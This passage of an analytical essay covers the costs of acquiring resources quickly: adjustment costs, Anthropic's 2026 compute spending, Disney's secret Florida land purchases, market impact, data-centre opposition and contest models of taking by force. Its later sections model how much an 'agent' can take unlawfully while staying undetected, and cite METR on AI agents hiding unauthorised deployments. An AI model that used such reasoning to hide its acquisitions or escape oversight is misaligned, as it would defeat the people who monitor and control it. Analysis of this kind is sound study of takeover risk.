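The difficulty is measuring q. The usual solution, described in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics* (Groth, 2017), is to divide the stock market's valuation of a firm by the cost of replacing its physical capital. This gives the average value of the firm's existing capital, but the decision to invest depends on the value of the next unit. *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q* (Hayashi, 1982) shows that for the two to be equal, production must have constant returns to scale, the adjustment cost must double when capital and investment both double, and the firm must be too small to influence the price of what it sells. The adjustment-cost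 formula I²/K meets the second condition.

A dominant firm does not meet the third condition. Part of its stock market value comes from its market position, which more capital would not duplicate, so its average q exceeds the value of its next unit of capital. When a firm has little competition, a high share price is therefore weaker evidence that rapid growth would be profitable.

### Time as an input

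Some resources are not for sale. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, give the examples of a reputation for quality and the trust of customers, which a firm has to build over years. They compare such resources to water in a bathtub. A firm can open the tap further at any moment, but the level takes time to rise, and some water always leaks out.

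Dierickx and Cool call the extra cost of hurrying this process "time compression diseconomies". Students who take a one-year business degree may learn less than those who take two years, even if the school doubles every input except time. Spending at a given rate on research for four years adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for two years. They say that, as in the theory of adjustment costs, diminishing returns set in because one input, time, is fixed.

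As in the example of the two data centres sharing a grid connection, one input did not double, and here that input is time. Suppose the know-how a laboratory gains is the square root of the product of its spending and the time it takes. Spending 4 units of money over four years yields 4 units of know-how. Gaining the same know-how in two years requires spending 8. Doubling both spending and time would double the know-how, so the process itself has constant returns.

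Dierickx and Cool also explain why having a lot of something can make it easier to get more. Laboratories that already know a lot are often better able to make the next discovery, and a product with many users attracts more. This is another reason to put K in the denominator of the adjustment cost.

Decay works against a large owner, however. If a firm loses a fifth of its capital each year to wear or obsolescence, and replacements cause as much disruption as additions, it pays a 20 per cent premium to stay the same size. To grow by 50 per cent in a year, it must buy new capital equal to 70 per cent of what it already has, at a 70 per cent premium. Dierickx and Cool conclude that a lead is extremely hard to maintain when a resource both decays quickly and takes time to build.

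The evidence that growing quickly raises costs consists more of examples than of measurements, and the best measurements suggest the opposite. Hawk and Pacheco‐de‐Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, estimated how the cost of 459 oil and gas projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010 depended on how long they took. On average, finishing a project one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Going faster would have reduced the cost of about 88 per cent of the projects, and only 12 per cent showed the expected increase in cost.

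A firm presumably keeps paying for staff, equipment and loans while a slow project produces nothing, so hurrying saves money up to a point and costs more beyond it. Hawk and Pacheco‐de‐Almeida conclude that fewer projects reach that point than the literature assumes. Larger firms and those with more experienced managers came closer to the efficient speed.

The formula I + I²/K leaves out this kind of waste, so it describes firms that already work efficiently. A competent newcomer to a badly run industry could build faster and more cheaply than the incumbents. The study is also about the speed of individual projects, whereas Penrose was concerned with how much a company takes on at once. A company that completes each project quickly might still be unable to manage ten at the same time.

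### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Some of the clearest recent figures on buying computing in a hurry come from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed on 2 November before a planned sale of shares. The table compares two quarters, using figures that Rijo, Nolan and Cape Fear Advisors took from the filing. The second quarter's computing cost is calculated from the percentage increase.

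| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to two items, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

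The loss is weak evidence about the cost of growing quickly, because Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without the donation charge. The adjusted margin is more informative because it excludes that charge and pay in shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin also fell, largely because of the more expensive computing, although adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly.

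Anthropic did not disclose how much more the short-term computing cost. If the premium explained the entire four-point fall in the margin, it was about $680 million. In that case, the computing bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $4.3 billion under longer contracts, a premium of about 16 per cent.

But the true premium could be well above or below 16 per cent, because several other things changed between the two quarters. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which alone would account for nearly three of the four points. Efficiency improvements raised the margin. Some of the second quarter's computing was probably short-term too, since Anthropic spent less on all other computing in the third quarter than on all computing in the second.

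The figures for spending on computing per dollar of revenue come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and they combine the effects of production, acquisition and the value of output. Without the price cuts, the third-quarter figure would have been 56 cents instead of 58, so about a fifth of the increase reflects lower prices for Anthropic's output. The rest reflects both the price of computing and the amount Anthropic used, including any used to develop future models, and the total bill doesn't show how much each contributed.

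Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the quarters while its computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of additional computing costs. That looks higher than the average computing cost per dollar of revenue in either quarter. The added revenue still exceeded the added computing costs, which may explain why Anthropic accepted the higher price.

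### Paying for the option to leave

Short-term computing arrives sooner and leaves the buyer free to stop, and part of its higher price pays for that freedom. Suppose an agent can't resell computing it doesn't use. It can commit now to pay 100 for computing that will arrive in two years, or wait and pay 130 only if it turns out to need the computing. If it is certain to need it, committing saves 30. If the chance of needing it is 70 per cent, waiting costs 91 on average, so it is better to wait. The two options cost the same on average when the chance is about 77 per cent.

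Anthropic's short-term spending may have gone toward renting computing from SpaceX. SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a customer it did not name. Cape Fear Advisors note that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, and that the amount closely matches Anthropic's short-term spending, although neither company's filing connects the two. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

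SpaceX is therefore free to leave as well. An agent that depends on a supplier who can withdraw within three months risks losing the computing it has, but it does not risk having to pay for years for computing that nobody needs.

### Ordering years ahead

Anthropic has responded to expensive short-term computing by committing to very large amounts in advance. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the filing of 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the slightly higher total from an amendment eight days later. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to fall due before the end of 2030.

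These amounts imply much slower growth than Anthropic's recent pace. In the third quarter, it spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion. Its commitments are 1.8 times that for the following twelve months, and average about three times that a year from then to the end of 2030. If the cost of computing kept rising by 77 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would be ten times as high after one year. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but it will have to find at short notice any computing it has not ordered in advance.

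Ordering early reduces the adjustment cost because suppliers can spread their own expansion over several years. It also lets Anthropic leave most of the construction to others. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic's promise to pay allows the owners to raise money for construction. The owners bear the adjustment costs first and will try to recover them in the rent.

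Some inputs take longer to obtain than others, and an agent saves most by starting with the slowest. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic secures data centre space early and waits to commit to chips until it knows more about its needs. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years and its chip leases for five, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic expects the programme's capacity to replace short-term computing and cost less.

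Nearly a quarter of the total, $213.8 billion, is for capacity that might never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors report that these agreements allow cancellation or depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can find financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, several months after SpaceX gains the right to withdraw. Anthropic could therefore lose its short-term computing before much of the conditional capacity is ready.

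The suppliers' financing is uncertain partly because so many are borrowing for the same purpose. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He had a financial interest in the matter, since SpaceX sells computing and would benefit if its competitors could not build.

Committing early lets an agent avoid paying more to acquire resources quickly, but it also exposes the agent to a greater risk that its growth will disappoint. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its commitments for the coming year, but it would need large revenues to cover the amount due by 2030.

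### Cheaper computing and expensive power

The price of an input can rise while the cost of the work it does falls. If a new chip costs 20 per cent more than the old one but does 50 per cent more work, each computation costs 20 per cent less. Anthropic reported that its computing had become more efficient in the same quarter that it complained about the price, and it cut its own prices to customers. Such gains can outweigh a moderate premium for buying quickly, though a buyer in less of a hurry would get the same gains and pay even less.

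New capacity should also bring the premium down. High prices for short-term computing give suppliers a reason to build more, and customers will stop renting at short notice once their long-term capacity arrives. If many data centres open at once, companies that signed long contracts at the height of the boom may then be the ones paying too much.

Electricity seems harder to obtain quickly, since power stations and grid connections take years to build. One reply is that AI companies can outbid other users. In the earlier example, power makes up a tenth of a data centre's cost, so doubling the price of power adds only 10 per cent to the total. The same increase could close a metal smelter, for which electricity is one of the largest expenses. The data centre could then use the smelter's share, which is consistent with the formula for residual supply.

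This reply is correct but incomplete, because there is a limit to how much an AI company can pay for power. If power made up a tenth of Anthropic's computing costs, it would take about 6 cents of each dollar of revenue. Doubling its price would lower the adjusted margin from 15 to about 9 per cent, and tripling it would leave about 3 per cent. Outbidding also works less well against another AI company that values power as highly, and it tends to provoke opposition from people who lose out. It adds no electricity, so without new power stations it can support expansion only until other users have little left to give up.

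### One buyer or a whole industry

Other companies were also looking for computing in 2026, so short-term capacity might have been almost as expensive even if Anthropic had not grown at all. In the earlier market where supply and demand both had an elasticity of 0.5, a buyer with a tenth of the market raises the price by 11 per cent if it doubles its purchases while the others' demand stays the same. If all buyers want twice as much at every price, the price doubles. Attributing that whole increase to the one buyer would overestimate its effect ninefold.

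A boom is also weak evidence about the long run. Mines had twenty years to respond in Boer and colleagues' long-run estimates, but the comparison from Anthropic's accounts is between two consecutive quarters, which gave its suppliers little time to expand.

The price of Anthropic's future long-term contracts would be better evidence. If it can rent ten times as much computing at the same price per unit, after allowing for better chips, the premium it paid in 2026 was for speed and flexibility. If each new multi-year contract has a higher price per unit than the last, and other buyers' growth does not explain the increase, Anthropic's size is also raising the price it pays.

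## How being noticed raises the cost

Sellers can raise their prices as soon as they learn who is buying and why, even if the buyer has taken very little of the supply. In 1964 and 1965, Walt Disney Productions secretly bought the land near Orlando, Florida, where it later built Walt Disney World. Florida Memory's *When Disney Came to Florida* (2014) reports that Walt Disney expected speculation to drive up land prices if word got out.

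Vagnini's *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida* is Disney's own history of the purchase. The lawyer Robert Foster set out to buy between 5,000 and 10,000 acres and thought it would take six months. He travelled as "Bob Price", and new companies with names like Tomahawk Properties held title to the land. After about 18 months Disney owned more than 27,440 acres, bought at an average price of $180 an acre, or roughly $4.9 million in total. Florida Memory gives a similar total, just over $5 million. *Land speculators play Disney's money machine*, a 1971 magazine article, gives an average of $350 an acre, which would make the total nearly twice as high.

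Land prices are harder to establish for the period after the Orlando Sentinel identified Disney as the buyer on 24 October 1965. Goldhaber (2004), in *History of the World, Part II*, writes that they jumped overnight from $183 an acre to around $1,000, but gives no source. His figure is plausible given letters from 1966, in which Foster told the owners of a ten-acre lot that an appraiser had valued it at $750 to $1,000 an acre. Disney eventually paid $1,500. The Walt Disney Company mentions a nearby acre that sold for $131,000 shortly after the announcement, but one acre in an unknown spot is weak evidence of the price of thousands of acres of swamp and scrub.

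At $1,000 an acre, the whole site would have cost about $27 million. Secrecy probably saved Disney less than the $22 million difference, because land beside a future theme park is worth more whoever owns it. If Disney had announced its plans first and faced such prices, it could also have gone elsewhere, such as to the site Foster had proposed near Daytona Beach.

Sellers began to react before they knew the buyer's name. The Orlando Sentinel's *How Our Mystery Grew* reports that land around the "mystery tract" started selling for more than the tract's average price while people were still guessing that the buyer was an aircraft or car manufacturer.

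An Indiana case provides better measurements. In late 2021 a state agency began buying farmland in Boone County for a technology district, paying well above the usual price, and it announced the project in 2022. *State-Led Land Acquisition and Farmland Prices* (Kunwar, Fiechter and colleagues, 2026) compares the county with its neighbours and the rest of the state. It finds that the county's farmland became roughly 40 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise have been, and stayed that way. The increase in neighbouring counties was about 7 per cent, with weaker statistical support, and it gradually faded.

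Kunwar and colleagues suggest that owners saw the agency's high prices and raised the lowest price they would accept, and that owners also expected development to make their land more valuable. The study doesn't separate the two effects, but both raise *a* in the earlier formula for the price of a bundle, w = a·q^(1/e), so every further purchase costs 40 per cent more whatever the elasticity. Being noticed therefore costs a buyer most when it still has most of its buying to do, whereas Disney had nearly finished when it was noticed.

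### Owners who wait

A buyer that needs particular pieces of land can also face holdouts, owners who refuse or delay selling in order to get a higher price. Suppose a project requires ten adjoining lots, each worth 5 to its owner, and the complete site is worth 100. The buyer has quietly bought nine lots for 5 each when the tenth owner hears of the plan. The last lot would raise the value of the buyer's land from 45 to 100, so the buyer would pay up to 55 for it. If the two sides split the gain equally, the lot costs 30. Every owner would like to sell last, but if all ten insist on 30, the land costs 300, which is more than the site is worth, and the project doesn't go ahead.

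The buyer's position is worse if it has already torn down the houses on the nine lots and they would now fetch only 20 in total. Adding the tenth lot then raises the value of the buyer's land by 80. If the tenth lot's owner demands all 80, the buyer will have spent 125 on a site worth 100. A buyer can protect itself with options, contracts that give it the right to buy later at a fixed price. It can then buy all the lots or none of them. Disney took options on its larger tracts.

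Foster had tried to avoid the site Disney chose, because a previous owner had divided part of it into five-acre lots and sold them by mail order in 1912 and 1913. Vagnini reports that Foster and his colleagues bought another 60 to 65 parcels, travelling as far as California and Rhode Island to find the owners. One man in Tennessee never sold, but Disney could plan around his five acres and built the park anyway. The owners of the ten-acre lot had little power over Disney for the same reason, and settled for $1,500 an acre after asking for $10,000.

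A holdout's power thus depends on how easily the buyer can do without what the holdout owns. A company that wants more chips can buy the same model from another reseller, but a data centre that is already built may have only one possible route for its power line.

In a company takeover the bidder doesn't need any particular shareholder, yet shareholders can still capture the whole gain. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980). Suppose a share is worth 100 under the present managers and would be worth 150 under the bidder, who offers 120 on condition that more than half of the shareholders accept. A small shareholder's decision won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, a share they kept is worth 150, more than the 120 offered. If it fails, they still have a share worth 100 whatever they decided.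 Everyone therefore keeps their shares and the bid fails, although all of them would have preferred 120 to 100. The bidder must offer the full 150 to succeed, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of making the bid.

Grossman and Hart suggested that shareholders might agree in advance to let a successful bidder take some of the value of the shares it doesn't own. If that lowers the value of those shares to 130, shareholders will sell at 130 and the bidder gains 20 on each. A bidder also gains 50 on every share it bought at 100 before anyone knew of its plans. Both the problem and this partial solution depend on what shareholders know, because people who don't know that their shares could be worth 150 have no reason to refuse 120. The problem also depends on there being many small shareholders, because someone who owns a third of the company knows that refusing could make the bid fail.

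Competing buyers can remove the gain even when no seller holds out. In *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986), the management scholar Jay Barney argued that if several firms know what a resource would be worth for a plan, they will bid its price up to that value. A firm can then profit only by luck or by knowing something the others don't. If an acre of scrub is worth $1,000 to anyone planning a theme park and three companies have the same plan, the winner pays about $1,000 and gains nothing. Disney paid $180 an acre because nobody else knew a theme park was coming.

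Barney's argument is weaker when the resource suits one buyer much better than the rest. If the acre is worth $1,000 to Disney and $300 to the next-best user, rivals drop out at $300 even if they know all of Disney's plans. The argument also applies only to resources that somebody sells, which excludes the reputations and customer trust that Dierickx and Cool described.

### What a purchase reveals

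On a stock exchange, traders usually can't see who is buying, but they can see that somebody is. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much this should move the price. In the simplest version of his model, which has a single round of trading, an insider knows what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers see only the total of all the orders, and competition forces them to set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

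Let S be the standard deviation of the asset's value, which measures how uncertain the market makers are about it, and N the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. Suppose the price rises by λ for each unit of net buying. If the asset is worth d more than the market makers expected, an insider who buys x units earns (d − λx)x on average. This profit is largest at x = d/(2λ). The market makers know that an insider would choose this amount, so they can work out how much a large total order should change their estimate of the value. The only λ consistent with both sides' reasoning is

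λ = S/(2N)

If the share's value has a standard deviation of $10 and the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, each share bought raises the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the share is worth $10 more than expected buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price by $5 on average, and makes $5,000. With twice as much noise trading, each share bought raises the price by only a quarter of a cent. The insider buys 2,000 shares and makes $10,000, and the price again rises by $5.

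Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage. In his model the price rises only because of what the purchase might reveal, not because anything becomes scarcer or more expensive to produce. Goldstein, in *Financial Markets*, explains λ as the market makers' protection against losing money to someone who knows more than they do. The model fits Florida loosely. Orlando's newspapers noticed dozens of large land sales near one county line, and those sales would have stood out less if many other people had been buying land there.

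In Kyle's model, buying twice as much moves the price twice as far. Measurements show a smaller effect. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, and for the whole series the average price change is close to

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

where Q is the total amount bought, V the amount that the whole market trades in a day, σ the typical size of a day's price movement, and Y a number near 1. If a share typically moves by 2 per cent a day, buying one per cent of the daily volume raises its price by about 0.2 per cent, and buying four per cent raises it by about 0.4 per cent. This is the square-root law of market impact.

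Under this law, doubling an order multiplies the total premium over the starting price by 2.83, compared with 4 in Kyle's model. But the premium is only a small part of the total cost, so the total cost only slightly more than doubles.

The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. The law puts the exponent at 0.5. Sato and Kanazawa estimated it for 2,299 samples of stocks and found an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated prices that followed the law exactly, the same method also gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so the small differences between stocks are probably statistical noise. The exponent was also close to 0.5 for individual traders.

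*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on Apple shares. The data did not identify traders, so Vasaikar had to guess which trades belonged to the same order. He estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a range of 0.32 to 0.66. The range excludes 1, the exponent at which impact would be proportional to order size, but the estimate adds little precision to the Tokyo result.

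It is unclear whether this price movement is a cost of being noticed. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, creating artificial series of orders that no single buyer had placed. These series moved prices exactly as much as real ones. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is mechanical and doesn't depend on what the buyer knows. But traders on the exchange are anonymous, so the test can't show how prices would react if the market recognised a buyer.

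Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law from the fact that price changes are almost impossible to predict. If an investor's steady buying made prices rise predictably, others would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. Each investor's effect on the price must then accumulate like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bonart says this happens even if nobody detects the investor. He also finds that when the investor has good information about where the price is going, impact becomes more nearly proportional to the amount bought, which is closer to Kyle's result.

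Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that the argument depends on detection. For the reaction to offset one investor's buying, the market would have to work out which anonymous trades came from that investor, which they consider implausible. Without detection, the argument implies that an isolated order, placed long after the investor's last one, should not follow the square-root law. The data they know of, including their own investment firm's, suggest that isolated orders do follow it, though they want to check this again. They think the volumes that buyers and sellers must trade explain the law.

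A patient buyer gains little in either case. Bouchaud and colleagues note that an order has about the same impact whether it makes up 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent of trading while it is being filled. The adjustment-cost formula in the previous section instead implies large savings from buying slowly.

The evidence for the law comes mainly from orders of up to about a tenth of a day's trading, so it is a poor guide to buying half a company. The price increases it describes also fade after the buying stops, whereas farmland in Boone County stayed expensive because owners there had learned something lasting about what their land could be used for.

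### Unlawful acquisition

When the Orlando Sentinel named Disney, the company kept all the land it had bought, and only later purchases cost more. Someone who acquires resources unlawfully can also lose what they already have. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker subtracted this expected loss from the gain. If a crime brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, then the crime is worth Y − pf on average. An offender who is risk-neutral in resources, meaning that a 50 per cent chance of gaining 100 is worth 50 to them, cares only about this average. A theft of 100 with a 10 per cent chance of a 500 fine is worth 50 to such a thief, and raising the fine to 1,000 makes it worth nothing. Becker pointed out that a society can therefore save on police by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely.

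Becker's p can depend on how much the offender takes. Suppose the chance of staying undetected after taking q units is exp(−cq), where c measures how much risk each unit adds, and that detection costs the offender everything. Average holdings are then

q·exp(−cq)

The table uses a c of 0.01.

| Amount taken | Chance of staying undetected | Average holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 19.5 |
| 50 | 61% | 30.3 |
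| 100 | 37% | 36.8 |
| 200 | 14% | 27.1 |
| 400 | 2% | 7.3 |

Average holdings have a slope of (1 − cq)·exp(−cq), so they peak at q = 1/c, which is 100 in this example. The chance of staying undetected at the peak is 1/e, or 37 per cent, whatever the value of c. Each extra unit adds the same amount if the offender escapes detection, but it also puts all the units already taken at greater risk. A monopsonist has a similar problem when buying one more unit raises the price of all the others. With constant returns, average output also peaks at q = 1/c, even though the hundredth unit is as productive as the first.

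An offender with lawful property to lose should take less. If detection would also make it lose H units that it acquired honestly, the best amount to take falls to 1/c − H. With c at 0.01, an agent that owns 60 units should take 40, and an agent that owns 100 should take nothing. A fine of the same size has the same effect if someone can collect it.

The risk of detection also grows with time if people can discover the holdings long after the offender took them. When each unit adds the same risk every year, keeping 100 units for two years instead of one lowers the chance of staying undetected from 37 to 14 per cent. The best amount to hold for two years is 50 units.

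### Does the risk rise with size?

The 37 per cent figure depends on every unit adding equally to the risk. If large holdings attract disproportionate attention, so that the chance of staying undetected is exp(−(cq)²), average holdings peak at 71 units, where that chance is 61 per cent. If the risk instead grows with the square root of the amount, as market impact does, they peak at 400 units, where the chance is 14 per cent. If the risk is the same for any amount, for instance because it comes from a single accomplice who might talk, average holdings have no peak.

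Disney's purchase was lawful, but it shows that size can make people notice a purchase without helping them identify the buyer. People noticed that someone was buying because so much land changed hands. They learned it was Disney after a reporter, Emily Bavar, asked Walt Disney directly and took his evasive answer as an admission, and she could have asked the same question if the purchase had been half as large.

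METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that in early 2026 agents inside leading AI companies could not have hidden an unauthorised deployment of significant scale from an active investigation. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR thought a minimal deployment was already plausible, which fits the assumption that larger ones are easier to find, but it did not estimate how quickly the risk of being found grows with size.

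### Does one discovery cost everything?

A police raid on one warehouse may leave the owner's others untouched. If each warehouse has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the owner loses only those the police find, an owner of ten keeps nine on average and an owner of a hundred keeps ninety. Detection then works like a 10 per cent tax, and acquiring more warehouses always raises the average number kept.

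Between these extremes, suppose a discovery costs the owner a fraction L of everything it took. Average holdings are

q·(1 − L·(1 − exp(−cq)))

If L is one half, average holdings keep rising with q, because the half that survives a discovery grows with the total. They peak only if L is above about 0.88. Even at 0.95, they fall after the peak but then rise again, passing their earlier high when the owner has taken about 8/c. The conclusion that detection limits growth therefore holds only if a discovery takes nearly everything the owner has.

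But one discovery can lead to others. Records in the first warehouse may reveal where the rest are, and people who have found one may search harder or organise against the owner. Suppose an agent with 100 units loses only 10, but c then rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the agent would lose everything at the next discovery, its chance of keeping the remaining 90 units is less than 3 per cent.

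## Human resistance as a cost of taking more

Neighbours can stop an acquisition even when the buyer breaks no law and the seller is eager. Project Jarvis was a planned data centre near Port St. Lucie, Florida, that would have used up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a medium-sized city, and brought in up to $13.5 billion of investment. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports that the developers tried to prevent objections by promising to build their own water facilities and hide the buildings from the road. They still lost a planning board vote in October 2025, and withdrew their application in February 2026 after Florida's governor proposed AI regulation.

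Several organisations count such cases, and their totals differ widely. Heatmap News found that in the first quarter of 2026 developers cancelled at least 20 projects, worth $41.7 billion, after local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion for that quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025, but it includes projects that opponents only delayed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period.

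The third quarter was worse for developers. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in those three months at about $130 billion, half the year's total so far. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives $64 billion for the quarter. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that the climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition, up from seven a year earlier. Heatmap News considers even its own figure too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. The counts all show that opposition grew between 2025 and 2026, but they differ on how much investment it stopped.

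Opposition wastes the developer's preparation, delays the project and leaves the developer with a poorer site. None of the sums above measures that loss, because a developer who cancels a $10 billion project has usually spent only a little of the money and can invest the rest elsewhere.

If a fraction r of proposals fails, a developer has r/(1−r) failures for every data centre it completes. Heatmap News found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, or one failure per success. If each failure costs 2 per cent of the price of a data centre, opposition adds only 2 per cent to the developer's costs. At a failure rate of 90 per cent it adds 18 per cent, and at 98 per cent it nearly doubles the cost. Opposition can therefore grow for a long time without costing developers much, and then quickly become prohibitive.

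### Bans and ballots

Where a ban applies, the failure rate is 100 per cent. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt new large data centres, for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The order applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

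Voters imposed more restrictions in November. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local ballot measures, all but one of which went against data centres. Opponents had presumably already organised in the communities that held these votes, so the result overstates how hostile the country is as a whole. But in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, a statewide poll found 71 per cent in favour of a temporary ban on new construction.

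Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A developer could replace a one-gigawatt site with forty 25-megawatt sites, but it would need forty grid connections and might provoke forty local campaigns. Rules like these make one large site harder to obtain than the same capacity spread across small sites, even if the large site would be more efficient to run.

The midterm elections of the same day are harder to interpret. Candidates who campaigned against data centres won across the country, including Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, who had promised to pause all new projects. By one estimate, her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity. But Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that the issue probably changed few votes. Whether it did matters for predicting the next election, but developers in Texas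 will face a governor who promised a pause in either case.

Opponents usually object to data centres regardless of who owns them. TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. A company that builds its first data centre in 2027 will face groups that formed to fight its competitors, much as a buyer pays more for copper because others are buying it too. The company can try to win people over with tax revenue, jobs or direct payments. One per cent of the investment in Project Jarvis would have been $135 million, but the people who live next to a site may not receive the money.

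### Taking by force

An agent that ignores the law doesn't need planning permission, but it has to overcome people who defend what they have. Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, which turns the efforts of two opponents into each one's share of the prize or chance of winning. Gordon Tullock and Jack Hirshleifer developed the usual version. If the attacker puts in effort x and the defender y, the attacker's share is

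p = x^m/(x^m + y^m)

where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, effort works like lottery tickets, so an attacker with 30 tickets against 10 gets 75 per cent. When m is large, a small lead wins nearly everything. Hirshleifer's example of a low m was trench warfare in the First World War, where defenders with machine guns could hold off much larger forces. Tanks and aircraft made superior numbers more decisive in the Second.

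Solving the formula for x gives the effort that a given share requires:

x = y·(p/(1−p))^(1/m)

The table shows this effort as a multiple of the defender's.

| Attacker's share | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 99 | 9.95 | 3.15 |

When m is 1, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes ten times as much effort as getting the first 90. The effort needed to acquire more resources therefore rises steeply even if returns to using them are constant. When m is 4, taking the first one per cent requires almost a third as much effort as the defender makes, about 32 times as much as going from 50 to 51 per cent. An attacker much weaker than the defender gets almost nothing, but one that matches the defender can take most of the rest with relatively little extra effort.

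### When the defender reacts

The table assumes that the defender's effort stays the same however much the attacker tries to take. In reality the defender will respond. Suppose m is 1, the prize is worth 100 to both sides, and the attacker commits its effort first, in full view. The defender then chooses y to make 100·y/(x+y) − y as large as possible, which gives

y = 10√x − x

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Attacker's share | Attacker's gain | Gain if effort costs half as much |
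|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 49 | 21 | 70% | 21 | 45.5 |
| 81 | 9 | 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50 |

The defender fights harder as the attacker's effort rises to 25. Beyond that, the attack is so strong that more defence isn't worth its cost, so the defender cuts back, and gives up when the attacker's effort reaches 100. An ordinary attacker stops at half of the prize, because overwhelming the defender costs more than the other half is worth. An attacker whose effort costs half as much takes the whole prize, so a moderate advantage in efficiency is enough for complete conquest.

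This model probably overstates how readily defenders surrender. People who expect to lose their freedom or their lives have more at stake than the resources the attacker wants. A defender who values the prize at 300 responds to an attack of 100 with an effort of 73 and keeps 42 per cent of the prize.

### Allies and distance

Other people may also help the defender. In international relations, balancing means that states join forces against one that threatens to dominate them. If ten countries each have a strength of 10 and m is 2, a country that attacks one other has an even chance of winning. If the other nine unite against it, its chance falls to about one in eighty.

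Countries don't automatically balance against a strong power, since each would prefer the others to do the fighting. Small shareholders facing a takeover bid have a similar problem. Between 1792 and 1809, France defeated or broke up five coalitions of European states. A sixth coalition forced Napoleon from power in 1814.

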